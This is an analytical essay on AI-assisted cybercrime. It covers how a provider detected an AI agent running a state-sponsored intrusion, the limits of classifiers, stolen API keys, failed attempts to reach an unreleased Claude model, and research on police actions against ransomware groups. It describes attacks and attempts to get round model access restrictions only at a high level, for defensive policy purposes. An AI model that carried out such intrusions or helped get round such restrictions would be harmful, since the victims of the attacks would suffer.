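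A state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as many medium-risk accounts, but scored the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. The difference was that an AI agent carried out one step after another and made tactical decisions itself, with people stepping in only at a few key moments.

Anthropic concluded that the most lasting sign of a dangerous user is a system that links the stages of an attack and runs them with little human input. To detect such a system, a provider has to follow activity across one or more sessions from the same account instead of judging each request separately. Administrators routinely list the accounts on a network, but an agent that does so at a dozen unrelated companies in a week, while collecting passwords and copying databases, deserves a closer look. A penetration tester may also have several clients,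 so someone should check whether the work is authorized before the provider closes the account.

Attackers also seem to be moving towards the stage where this kind of monitoring is most useful. In Anthropic's data, the use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves of the year, while its use for finding accounts inside networks rose. The share of banned accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, which could reflect either more dangerous users or better detection of them.

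Monitoring long sessions reduces privacy, because a provider has to examine more of what its honest customers do. This is easier to justify when an agent is acting on other people's computers than when a customer is translating a letter.

### Work that looks innocent

Translating messages and sorting large collections of documents are among the most ordinary uses of a language model. Lawyers and extortionists both search thousands of files for important contracts.

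Even an accurate classifier would struggle to pick out extortionists' file-sorting jobs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100,000 such jobs comes from an extortionist, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest jobs. In a million jobs, it would catch nine of the ten from extortionists and flag about 10,000 honest ones. When misuse is this rare, most alarms will be false unless the classifier almost never flags honest users.

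Knowing where the files came from would make the decision much easier. The lone extortionist of 2025 used the same agent to break in, take the data and analyse the victims' finances, so the provider could connect the analysis to the theft. A provider that saw only the analysis would have much less evidence. Detecting the theft may therefore be the best way to prevent AI from helping with stolen files.

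### Open-weight models and stolen accounts

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is largely true of a model that people can use only through the developer's service. But the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban people who run it on their own computers.

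How much this weakens other companies' safeguards depends on the task. A fairly modest model may be good enough to translate a ransom note or sort files, though The Gentlemen had trouble working out how to set one up. Long intrusions are more demanding because mistakes accumulate. If an intrusion has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete about 67% of intrusions, while one that is right 90% of the time would complete about 12%. Agents can retry failed steps, so the real gap would be smaller, but a slightly weaker model could still complete far fewer intrusions.

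Criminals' behaviour suggests they don't regard all models as interchangeable. Several attackers in Anthropic's September report stole companies' access keys for AI services. One used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the hacktivist who built the search engine for stolen records ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. But stolen access is free, can be resold and makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner, so criminals might want it even if an open-weight model worked equally well.

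Another group provides better evidence. It had already stolen keys to several providers' models, but still tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not released, evidently because it expected that model to be worth the effort. The restrictions on that model blocked every attempt.

Stolen keys create a problem for both bans and verified access, because the account belongs to a genuine customer. If a provider closes the account, the customer loses the service and the criminal may have another key. A sudden change in how an account is used could reveal the theft, so providers need to keep monitoring customers after approving them.

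If open-weight models keep improving, safeguards on the leading models will mainly delay criminals' access to new capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen defences before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. OpenAI sells AI to defenders, so it benefits from this argument, but the reasoning is sound. Nobody knows how long the window will last, and a delay helps only if companies use it to fix their systems.

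### Measures outside AI companies

Companies can protect themselves without knowing whether an attacker uses AI, or which model. Fixing a software flaw with a patch stops attacks on that flaw, whether a person or an AI agent attempts them. Every confirmed break-in during the Rhysida affiliate's AI-assisted attacks involved leaked passwords, default passwords or unpatched software, so ordinary precautions would probably have stopped many of the attacks.

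Strong login checks require something besides a password, such as a physical security key. They are especially useful against AI-written phishing because they don't depend on an employee noticing that a message is fake. The best ones work only on the real website, so even an employee who believes the message cannot give the attacker a usable login.

Attackers can respond to both measures by moving on to someone else. If ransomware groups already have more possible victims than they can handle, one company's patches protect that company but may not reduce the total number of attacks. The total should fall only when so many companies improve their defences that suitable victims become scarce. Backups, by contrast, reduce what an attacker earns from a victim even after a successful break-in.

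Controls on payments apply later in the attack and can affect many groups at once, because a few services launder much of the ransom money. Freezing payments can also help individual victims. After the Cl0p group's cryptocurrency was frozen, Maastricht University recovered more than it had paid in ransom because the price of Bitcoin had risen, but the group kept operating.

### What happened after police action

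That case comes from *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, a 2024 conference paper by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, which is the best available comparison of interventions against ransomware groups. They examined arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency freezes, leak-site takedowns and the release of free decryption tools. They used leak-site data on 12,250 victims of 134 groups, up to March 2024, to see what each group did after an intervention.

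The researchers found 29 interventions but could not test 12 of them, because the group had already stopped (four cases) or changed its name (eight cases). Of the 17 groups still active, eight continued after the intervention, seven stopped and two changed their names.

Rebranding after an intervention was less common than many experts expected, but the figure of two in 17 may be too low. Hive and NetWalker, which the researchers counted as having stopped, may have returned later under other names, although Hive's operators said they had sold their software to a separate group. Eight groups had also rebranded before an intervention, which suggests that rebranding can help criminals stay ahead of the police.

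Grouping the study's results by whether police or others took down the leak site gives a clearer picture:

| Intervention against an active group | Stopped | Continued | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included a leak-site takedown | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not include one | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Takedowns look more effective than most of the experts interviewed had expected. Nine of the 13 had thought the effect would be mainly symbolic. But the researchers counted a group as stopped if it posted no new victims, so they would have miscounted a group that lost its leak site and kept attacking in private.

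Some groups would also have closed without any intervention, since the median group in the Australian study was active for only 1.36 years. The researchers tested only whether the number that stopped was greater than zero, which is therefore a very weak test. A better test would compare these groups with similar ones that the police did not target over the same period.

Groups that continued generally posted fewer victims afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The periods before and after also differed greatly in length. LockBit's third version had 1,574 victims before the February 2024 takedown and 19 after, but the data ended within weeks of it.

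In June 2021, police arrested six people who allegedly laundered money for Cl0p, with little visible effect on the group. Cl0p had posted 66 victims by then and posted another 464 by March 2024. The later period was longer, and victim counts don't measure income, but the group's continued activity fits the view that established groups can usually find another way to launder their ransoms.

Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent, varied interventions instead of one large operation. This is a reasonable way to keep criminals uncertain, but 17 cases are too few to show that it works better, and the researchers call for more controlled studies.

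The data also end before the recent cases of ransomware affiliates using AI agents. A group that loses its site and control panel has to rebuild them, and The Gentlemen's administrator claimed to have built a panel with AI in three days. If AI shortens the interruption after a takedown, refusing to help a gang rebuild its systems could matter most in the weeks that follow. AI providers could prepare by asking the police which groups' systems they have just seized.
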